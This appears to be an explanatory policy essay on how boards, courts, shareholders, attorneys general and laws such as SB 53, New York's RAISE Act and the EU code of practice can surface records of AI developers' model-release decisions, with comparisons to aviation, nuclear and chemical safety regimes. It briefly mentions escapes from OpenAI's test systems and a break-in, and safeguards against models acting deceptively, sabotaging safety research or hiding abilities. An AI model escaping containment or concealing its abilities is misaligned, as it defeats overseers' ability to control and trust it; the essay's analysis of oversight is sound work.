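The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, a company that made only ice cream and whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to a case summary by VanHofwegen, managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, and the shareholder who sued said that the board minutes for that year never mentioned them. The law firm Troutman notes that the board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule that managers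 must keep it informed.

A lower court had dismissed the claim because it thought the shareholder was complaining about how well Blue Bell's controls worked, not whether they existed. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports that the Supreme Court disagreed and concluded that the facts supported an inference that the board "made no effort" to monitor the safety of the company's only product. Blue Bell had pointed out that it followed food regulations and that managers reported to the board on operations, but the court wanted to see a safety system that reached the directors. An AI developer could have the same gap if its executives ran a detailed safety framework and told the board little about it.

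### What the judge in the Boeing case inferred from silence

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) followed the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. None of the board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety, and managers' regular reports to the board left it out, according to CaseBriefsCo's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. Boeing's internal Safety Review Board had no way of reporting to the directors. According to an article on JD Supra, when the crashes came up, the minutes showed a focus on restoring "profitability and efficiency, but not product safety".

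Boeing had already given the shareholders documents about the board's oversight, and it had every reason to include any exculpatory information, meaning anything that would tend to clear the directors. The judge therefore thought it reasonable to infer that "exculpatory information not reflected in the document production does not exist" (quoted by the law firm Weil Gotshal, 2021).

Readers can't infer that a record doesn't exist because an AI company's public statements don't mention it. When OpenAI explained why it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it left out what its Safety Advisory Group had advised. That omission is weak evidence that the group gave no advice, because nobody had required OpenAI to search its files and produce any.

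Even in court, the inference is provisional, because at this stage a judge assumes that the shareholders' specific allegations are true and draws reasonable inferences in their favour. Both cases later settled, with the Boeing directors' insurers paying $237.5 million, so no trial established what either board had discussed.

### Why these claims are hard to win

The court in the Boeing case called such claims "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" on which to win a judgment, according to Mondaq (2021). It let the claim against the directors proceed but dismissed those against Boeing's officers, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. Directors who make a genuine attempt at oversight are not liable just because it fails.

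On paper, OpenAI and Anthropic have much more safety oversight than Blue Bell or Boeing had. OpenAI has its Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic has promised its directors regular safety reports. A shareholder who argued that OpenAI's committee had too few staff would be criticising the quality of the oversight, which is rarely enough to support a claim that directors breached their duty of oversight.

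The shareholder would probably have to show that directors knew of a warning and ignored it. For the Hugging Face break-in, the shareholder might have to show that they learned of the June alert and did nothing before the tests resumed in July. OpenAI has not published what it told the directors, or when. Minutes could hurt the directors if they don't mention safety for a long period, which suggests that the directors weren't overseeing it, or if they record a warning but no response, which suggests that the directors ignored it.

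### Which records shareholders can demand

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Both lawsuits relied on documents obtained this way. The company can insist on confidentiality, so an inspection may not make anything public.

Delaware narrowed its law in March 2025 by listing the company records a shareholder can ask to see. The list includes board minutes, records of board decisions and the papers given to directors in connection with those decisions, but not staff emails or chat messages. Judges previously had more freedom to decide which documents a shareholder needed. In a 2019 case about the software company Palantir, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to see emails because the company had conducted the relevant business informally.

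| Record of a safety decision | Whether a shareholder could inspect it |
|---|---|
| Minutes of the board or a board committee | Yes, if they relate to a proper purpose |
| Slides shown to directors before a vote | Yes, on the same condition |
| Slides from a briefing with no vote | Unclear, because the list refers to papers connected with board actions |
| Advice from a management safety group | Not normally, unless it went to the directors |
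| Staff emails and chat messages | Only under the law's exceptions |

There are two main exceptions. If the company has no minutes, a judge can order it to produce their functional equivalent, such as an email thread in which the directors made the decision. A judge can also order it to produce other specific records if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are essential.

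The first exception gives companies an odd incentive to keep brief, uninformative minutes. A company with such minutes can offer those and keep its directors' messages private, while a company with no minutes may have to hand the messages over. Delaware changed the law partly to reduce the cost of broad demands for documents, and narrower demands do reduce it. But in the hypothetical release described earlier, a shareholder might see only that the release was approved. The shareholder could not get the advisory group's 4 to 1 vote or the head of safeguards' written objection unless someone had sent them to the board.

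Those messages could still come out in discovery if a lawsuit got that far. But shareholders need specific facts to reach discovery, and at a company where people argue about safety in chat channels, many of those facts will be in the chats.

OpenAI's structure also makes its safety records harder for shareholders to obtain. Since October 2025 a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the business, which is a public benefit corporation with outside shareholders. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, so its minutes are the nonprofit's records. A shareholder of the business could ask for the company's board papers but probably could not get the committee's minutes. State attorneys general, who supervise charities, have a stronger claim to them.

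### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware won concessions from OpenAI because it needed them not to oppose its restructuring. The main terms are in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's matching announcement, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

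On safety and security issues, directors of the business "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" except OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the business, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as the directors.

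For directors, this rule is much stricter than anything in OpenAI's safety frameworks, but it may make the records less informative. Minutes that showed directors comparing a safety risk with $40 million in lost sales would be evidence that they had broken the rule, so they have a legal reason to leave out the cost of delay. They could also discuss money in terms of the mission, for example by arguing that revenue pays for safety research or that a less careful rival would benefit from a delay. Such arguments will sometimes be sincere, but the minutes alone may not show when.

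The rule applies to directors, but OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate normally decides whether to release a model. The memorandum doesn't specifically tell executives to ignore revenue when they decide, so commercial pressure could affect the decision before the committee sees it.

The memorandum also does not require anyone to keep minutes of the committee's work or send them to the attorney general. Senior staff of the business must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give the office timely information about its operations and progress, but the memorandum does not mention individual launch decisions.

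### What the Safety and Security Committee has done

Kolter testified about the committee's work at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. According to the transcript quoted by the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026), he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for more information before a final review had also caused delays many other times, and that nobody had pushed back.

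This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's directors have affected a launch. It comes from a witness with direct knowledge, though he was describing his own committee's performance and appeared for OpenAI. He did not say in the quoted passage how many models the committee had reviewed, so the two requests don't show how often it intervenes. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays were too short for anyone to mind.

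OpenAI has not published the dates of the two requests, the models involved, the committee's reasons or the length of the delays. Both requests came before the Hugging Face break-in and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, so they are not evidence of the committee's part in either. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes from OpenAI's test systems.

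A written consent that the nonprofit's directors signed on 15 September 2024 defines the committee's powers. It is also private, and the memorandum quotes only part of it. A separate contract is supposed to give the committee an effective right of approval over the business's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must give that contract to California's attorney general but doesn't have to publish it. Without these documents, outsiders can't tell whether, for example, OpenAI needs the committee's approval to resume a risky test.

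Critics also question the committee's capacity and independence. *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the business, and the committee's members are part-time directors. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* notes that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's deadline for adding a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

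The nonprofit also has a financial interest. It received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, plus the right to more shares if the business's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. The coalition Not For Private Gain warned in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that this could bias the committee in favour of speed. The concern is reasonable, but nobody has shown that the financial interest changed a decision.

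### The missing annual report

OpenAI's first report on its mission could close some of these gaps. The memorandum requires the business to publish a report demonstrating its progress at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found that none had appeared by September 2026 and expected the first soon, because OpenAI had completed the restructuring in late October 2025. None appears to have come out by early December, although OpenAI may have published one that drew little attention.

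The coalition wants the report to explain how and when the committee has used its authority, what staff and money it has, and how managers told it about safety incidents. The memorandum doesn't specifically require any of this, so OpenAI might satisfy it with a report about scientific research and charitable grants. Readers would learn very little from such a report about decisions to release models.

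### Subpoenas and California's lawsuit

Attorneys general can also investigate, and their subpoenas can reach emails, chat messages and test logs, which avoids the main limits of section 220. In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena with questions about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry that began with the Hugging Face break-in.

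Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the break-in the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office said the full extent of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions". OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would continue to share information with the attorney general, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

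Bonta's statement about OpenAI's culture is an allegation, and the public accounts of the lawsuit don't quote any internal document showing that someone chose speed over safety. But the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, and both demands make commercial records relevant. If the case reaches discovery, the state could ask who approved restarting the tests on 7 July and what a longer pause would have cost.

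On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made a similar demand, ordering OpenAI and Anthropic to provide documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Investigators generally keep such documents confidential unless they bring a case, so officials may learn how a company made a decision long before the public does.

### Anthropic's trust and its duties as a listed company

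Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no mission-only rule like the one OpenAI accepted. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. They may openly consider the revenue lost by delaying a model, so their minutes could record this without suggesting a breach of duty.

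However, the law gives directors wide discretion over the balance. They meet the duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that a person of sound judgment could approve. That gives them a reason to record that they read the risk evidence, but much less reason to record how heavily they weighed it. As The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* points out, the board of such a company decides how to weigh the competing interests and what to report about them. Delaware requires a report to shareholders only every two years.

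Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to give the public benefit more weight. Anthropic announced in 2023 that the trust would hold a special class of shares with the power to elect a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

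The trustees receive Anthropic's risk reports, and the directors they elect can inspect company records much more freely than ordinary shareholders. The trustees may therefore be the outsiders best placed to learn how Anthropic weighs safety against revenue, though they have no general duty to tell the public. Anthropic has not published a count, like Kolter's, of how often the trust or the board has delayed a model.

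Anthropic went public in November 2026, which added a different kind of disclosure. Before a company sells shares to investors, it must give them a prospectus describing its finances and the main risks to its business. The company and its directors can be liable if the prospectus is misleading, so they have a strong reason to mention safety problems that could hurt investors.

Anthropic's statement to the US securities regulator about automated AI research, described earlier, is the clearest example so far. It suggests that securities law can lead a company to disclose its expectations about future models, which safety tests of a current model do not cover.

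As a listed company, Anthropic must also publish quarterly accounts, update its description of the main risks and explain the board's role in overseeing risk. It can't safely present a danger as hypothetical if it has already happened. A federal appeals court revived part of a shareholder lawsuit against Facebook in 2023 because the company had warned that outsiders might misuse personal data when one already had. But these rules protect investors, so a decision that endangers the public but has little effect on the company's value may not have to be disclosed. Nothing obliges Anthropic to publish its minutes.

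Financial figures help outsiders estimate the missing cost of delay. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures cited in The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker wants to be the app store for AI*. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, a six-week delay at that quarter's rate would cost about $535 million in lost sales. The 10% is invented, and only the company's forecast could replace it, but the calculation shows the scale of the commercial pressure.

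OpenAI has put off its stock market listing until 2027 at the earliest. Sam Altman told reporters in September that he did not want "to put additional pressure right now". This was a rare acknowledgement that investors' expectations could make the company's decisions harder.

### Minutes written by lawyers

Board minutes may be poor evidence if lawyers draft them to protect directors. After the Boeing ruling, the law firm Weil Gotshal reminded boards to document their safety oversight in a form they could later give to shareholders. A line such as "the board discussed safety" may now show only that the company's lawyers were responding to the ruling.

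This makes reassuring entries less valuable as evidence and their absence more revealing. Suppose that lawyers record 95% of genuine safety discussions because the record helps the directors. A board that never discussed safety would then be 20 times as likely to have minutes with no safety discussion as a board that did. If lawyers recorded only half of the discussions, the ratio would fall to two. If OpenAI's minutes don't mention the cost of delay, the omission is much harder to interpret, because the mission-only rule gives the lawyers a reason to leave it out.

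Specific entries are also harder to invent than general ones. A formal request to delay a model should have left a record of the date, the reason and management's reply, and the launch schedule should have changed afterwards. An attorney general could test Kolter's testimony by comparing the committee's minutes with the calendar the product team kept for its own purposes.

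## What the law now requires developers to record and keep

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act now cover what the largest AI developers must record. All three require companies to describe how they assess severe risks. Only the European code requires them to explain why they went ahead with a particular model, and none requires them to mention revenue, competitors or launch dates.

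| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: code of practice, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Published July 2025; fines under the AI Act possible from August 2026 |
| Must the company write down its reasons for a decision? | Only for changing its framework or redacting a published document | Much as in California | Yes: why the risk is acceptable and how the company decided to proceed |
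| Must commercial considerations appear? | No | No | No |
| Can an official see the original? | No express right to inspect it, though the attorney general can use a subpoena | No clear right, though the regulator can make further rules | Yes: the model report without redactions, and other documents on request |
| How long must the company keep records? | Five years for text it redacts from published documents | Five years for the same | Ten years for documentation on a model; five years for serious incidents |

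### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including internal governance and how it reviews risks and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company.

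SB 53 requires only a general description and doesn't specify who should make the decision, whether anyone should take minutes or what should happen to a dissenting opinion. But a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law, so a voluntary promise in the framework to keep a record can become a legal duty. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* promises a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risk.

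This also gives companies a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain calls the *Frontier Governance Framework* a "watered-down version" of the *Preparedness Framework*, noting that the newer document omits the duty to stop development at the Critical level and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. OpenAI can still follow the stricter policy, but it wrote the newer one specifically to comply with SB 53.

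With each major new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may learn from them of a danger the public doesn't know about, but SB 53 doesn't expressly let officials inspect the full assessment to check whether the summary is fair.

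A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It must therefore explain why it changed its rule for releasing models, but not why it released a particular model under that rule.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether the company has followed its framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which gives an honest company a reason to keep records. Suppose the developer in the invented release had announced in June that its safeguards met its target. A May memo recording the true figure, 96% against a target of 99%, would help the state prove its case. If the tests had shown 99% and no one had found a flaw in them until August, a May memo recording that result would help the company.

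#### Redaction and retention

Companies can redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The retention rule applies only to information a company has redacted from a published document. If the invented developer published its test results but blacked out the success rate, it would have to keep that figure. The advisory group's 4 to 1 vote was never part of a published document, so SB 53 would not require the company to keep a record of it unless the company's own framework did.

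The attorney general can still subpoena unpublished records, but that can be slow. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". If so, the state had received almost nothing that OpenAI staff wrote to one another. OpenAI disputes the state's account of its cooperation.

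#### Incidents and whistleblowers

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition requires someone to be hurt or a catastrophic risk to materialize. The Hugging Face break-in did not qualify, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico. SB 53 therefore didn't require OpenAI to report the episode that later led the state to sue it. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing.

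The whistleblower rules come closest to protecting a record of dissent. Large developers must let safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company and must give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation. They must share the reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone accused in a report. A serious warning should therefore reach the board with management's response, something Blue Bell and Boeing had no system to ensure.

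SB 53 also bars companies from punishing these employees for reporting to the attorney general or a federal authority. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

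These protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. The head of safeguards in the invented case would qualify, but the finance analyst who estimated the $40 million cost of delay probably would not. A separate California law protects employees more generally when they report lawbreaking. SB 53 doesn't count contractors or former employees as safety staff, and it doesn't protect conversations with journalists, such as those in which OpenAI staff described the rushed GPT-4o tests.

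#### Penalties

Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the framework and reporting rules, up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 11 minutes at its second-quarter 2026 rate. The maximum fine is far less than the $40 million the invented company would have lost by waiting, so the law's influence probably depends more on publicity and the threat of a wider lawsuit than on fines. Members of the public cannot sue over a breach, but whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

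### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She had objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations" without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so no developer has yet had to comply.

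The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have preserved more records than the enacted one. It would have required developers to keep their safety protocol, and records of any revisions, for as long as the model was in use plus five years, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). Developers would also have had to give the attorney general and the state's homeland security agency access to the unredacted protocol, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

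Under the amended act, developers can redact published documents for the same reasons as in California and must keep the unredacted information for five years, according to Davis Polk, a law firm. They must also send quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use to New York's Department of Financial Services, unless it agrees to another schedule. Neither version required a company to record why it released a particular model, but the original act would have let officials see the full policy the company was supposed to follow.

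The department, which supervises banks and insurers, may eventually make up for some of this. The amendments gave it broad power to make and enforce rules for AI developers, and it could try to use that power to require decision records or access to originals. How far the power extends will be unclear until the department writes the rules.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health or safety. They can show compliance by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

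The safety and security chapter requires a model report for each model it covers. Companies must normally give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time they put the model on the European market. The report has to contain:

- A detailed justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the safety margin.
- The reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.
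- A description of how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders' advice influenced the decision.

This explains why OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a written justification and the conditions that could undermine it. Of the three sets of rules, only the code would have required the company in the invented release to record more than the bare approval. The company would have had to explain how and why it decided to accept safeguards that blocked 96% of harmful requests. A full answer would arguably include the advisory group's vote, but the code doesn't specifically require a record of votes, rejected options or the cost of delay. The company could truthfully write that the chief executive had approved the release after reviewing expert advice, and leave out what the advice was.

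Companies must also decide who is responsible for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, monitoring it and providing assurance that the controls work. Under the code, they should assign these responsibilities at board and management level and provide enough staff and money. A record of who holds each responsibility should make it easier to work out who ought to have made a decision, but it doesn't prove who actually made it.

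The retention rules are also broader than the American ones. Signatories must keep detailed documentation on a model, including its tests and safeguards, for at least ten years after it goes on the market, and records of serious incidents for at least five years. They must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, to show the AI Office that they followed the code. They don't have to store this information in one place and can compile it when the office asks. Every record in such a file may have been made at the time of the decision, but the company chooses which ones to include afterwards, so an official would need to ask about gaps.

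The AI Act lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act requires and any other information needed to check compliance. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Developers can also be fined for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request.

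The AI Office must keep trade secrets confidential, and companies need to publish only summaries of their model reports, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The European rules can therefore produce a good record that the public never sees. They also cover decisions to hold a model back less well than decisions to release one. For example, OpenAI would not have had to send the AI Office a model report on GPT-6.1 Astra if it never put the model on the European market.

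### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a framework without knowing how the company applied it.

OpenAI had treated the model as High risk for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said the *Preparedness Framework* therefore required special safeguards against misalignment, to stop the model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

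OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if High cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report published with the model.

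The timing of that explanation helps OpenAI, because it published its interpretation before the Midas Project complained, but by then it was also ready to release the model. An earlier document, such as notes from a Safety Advisory Group meeting or guidance written for a previous model, would show whether staff had always understood the rule this way or adopted this reading when the launch depended on it. A decision record would also contain the evidence on autonomy, any objections and an estimate of how long the extra safeguards would have taken. It would be hard to argue that commercial pressure explained their absence if staff had expected them to take a day, but the question would be more serious if the estimate was two months.

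Even a perfect record would not settle whether OpenAI broke the law, because a court would have to decide what the published framework required, and a company's private understanding might not override its public wording. The good-faith exemption in SB 53 applies to false statements, not to a failure to follow the framework, so OpenAI could have broken the law even if it honestly believed it was complying. If the clarification materially changed the framework instead of explaining it, SB 53 would also have required OpenAI to publish the modified version with a justification.

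No authority appears to have taken public action on the complaint by early December 2026, though an investigation could be confidential. The California Attorney General's Office has said it is monitoring compliance with state law across the AI industry. Its November lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has yet decided how precisely a framework must be worded before a company can be penalised for breaking it.

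### Whether to require fuller records

Two California laws signed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, add to the state's existing rules. AI auditors will have to register with the state, keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and report whether the audited company followed its internal safety standards. But companies don't have to commission an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

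In November, a state report written with four outside experts recommended making independent verification compulsory for major developers. The verifiers would give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts also want to protect contractors and former employees who report dangers, and to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. These changes, which would need legislation, would help officials see evidence that companies now keep private, but the published summaries don't mention a duty to record the commercial reasons for a decision.

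Critics of SB 53 argued that even its lighter requirements could burden developers and slow innovation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Drafting is probably a small part of the cost of a full decision record. If it took ten people a week each, at an invented cost of $5,000 per person, the total would be $50,000, or about 0.1% of the $40 million in the invented case. Delays while lawyers review the record, and the risk that an opponent will use it in court, could cost much more.

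Large companies can absorb these costs more easily than small ones. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that OpenAI's request for a tougher law might help it keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. SB 53's revenue threshold already exempts smaller companies from most of the law's duties, and lawmakers could apply the same threshold to decision records. The law's supporters argue that a common rule protects careful companies. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in a press release (California State Senate) that putting voluntary commitments into law would "establish a level playing field".

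Detailed rules could also become outdated. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, warns that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could expose the public to serious risks. It favours letting companies design their own safety practices while governments check the results. This is a good argument against writing specific tests into law, but a weaker one against requiring developers to record who approved a release and why, since that information should remain useful however the technology changes.

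Paper compliance is harder to prevent. A company that must give reasons can have its lawyers write acceptable ones, just as lawyers can draft board minutes to protect directors. A company required to estimate the cost of delay might simply give a low figure. Officials could check that figure against the company's own sales forecasts, and check whether the company later met the conditions of approval.

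Better records also create a security risk, because a detailed account of a weakness in a model's safeguards could help an attacker. California's lawmakers accepted this argument when they exempted incident reports and internal risk summaries from public records requests. But a company can keep a document for ten years without publishing it, and an inspector can read it on the company's premises without taking a copy. Limiting who sees a record of why a model was released can therefore address the security risk while still requiring the company to write one.

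## Safety records in aviation, nuclear power and the process industries

US nuclear plants have had to keep quality records since 1970, chemical plants have had to audit their safety arrangements since 1992, and rules issued in 2015 require airlines to run formal safety management systems. Government inspectors can read the original records. These industries therefore offer the best evidence of what a legal duty to keep fuller records might achieve at AI developers. In some of their disasters, however, managers went ahead even though someone had recorded the danger in writing.

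### What operators must write down

A safety management system is an organisation's documented arrangements for finding hazards, controlling risk, checking the controls and assigning responsibility. The US aviation rules in eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* require an airline to keep records of the "outputs" of its risk assessments, such as a finding that a risk is acceptable and a list of controls. They don't specifically require records of rejected options, the cost of a control or staff objections.

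The aviation rules are stricter about who decides. Each company must name an accountable executive, who has final authority over operations, controls the money and staff, and keeps ultimate responsibility for safety. The company must also identify which levels of management may accept a risk. If a manager below those levels accepts one, an inspector can object without judging whether the decision was sensible.

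The FAA, the US aviation regulator, originally applied these rules only to the larger airlines. In 2024 it extended them to others, including aircraft manufacturers such as Boeing, which have until May 2027 to comply. Manufacturers must also let employees report hazards confidentially and send the FAA a summary of the reports every six months.

The nuclear rules address commercial pressure more directly. CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50*, a copy of the US quality requirements, requires the people who check quality to have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when these conflict with safety. Each inspection record must identify the inspector, the result, whether it was acceptable and what staff did about any deficiency. Auditors cannot be directly responsible for the area they audit.

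Inspectors from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, interview staff and examine the records behind the written procedures. The NRC also publishes lists of inspections where it found breaches. The latest entry on its list for poor records, in *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)*, is from 2014, and the latest on its list for poor audits is from 2023. Few recent entries could mean better records or fewer inspections, but the public can still see which companies fell short.

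OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, requires chemical plants that handle large quantities of dangerous substances to have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and working methods, except for "replacements in kind", according to the J. J. Keller Compliance Network. The procedures must cover the technical reason for a change, its effect on safety and who has to authorise it. A plant manager can replace a valve with an identical one without following these procedures, but must follow them to fit a cheaper design.

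The employer must also certify at least every three years that its safety procedures "are adequate and are being followed", as quoted in DOE (2004), a US Energy Department handbook. This review covers both adequacy and compliance, whereas Anthropic's outside review covers only compliance. But a chemical company can use its own staff as auditors. Washington State requires more openness, at least towards workers. Under the Washington State Legislature's *WAC 296-67-371*, auditors must consult experienced operators, employees can read the report, and the employer has 60 days to answer their written comments.

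Britain relies more on safety cases, structured arguments that have also inspired proposals for AI. The company that runs a nuclear site writes and owns the safety case, and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assess it. Operators of the most hazardous chemical sites write similar safety reports.

| | US aviation | US nuclear | US chemical plants | British major hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
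| Main records | Results of risk assessments and safety checks | Logs, tests, inspections, audits and corrective action | Change procedures; audit reports and responses | Argument that the operator has controlled the risk |
| How long | While a control remains relevant; five years for checks | Operator sets the period within regulatory limits | Two most recent audit reports | Operator keeps the case up to date |
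| Who inspects | FAA | NRC | OSHA or a state agency | ONR or the Health and Safety Executive |
| Must the cost of safety appear? | No | No | No | In effect yes, if the operator refuses a measure because of its cost |

### The British test for refusing a safety measure

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 court case about a coal mine, established that an employer may refuse a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert. The Health and Safety Executive's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that employers must therefore adopt some measures whose costs exceed their benefits in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

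HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The chance of it happening is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. To value the deaths that the company could prevent, HSE multiplies the number of deaths by an official value for each, by the annual chance and by the years of operation:

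20 × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £6,684

The injuries bring the total to £9,283. Because the accident would be so severe, HSE multiplies this by a "disproportion factor" of up to 10, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. The company would have to justify using a smaller factor.

UKOPA (2025), which represents British pipeline operators, called the example trivial because such a sum would not pay to reduce the risk significantly on most buildings. It also objected that the choice of factor is subjective. HSE accepts that it has no formula for choosing it, and its specialists start from rules of thumb: 2 for low risks to the public, 3 for risks to workers and 10 for high risks to the public.

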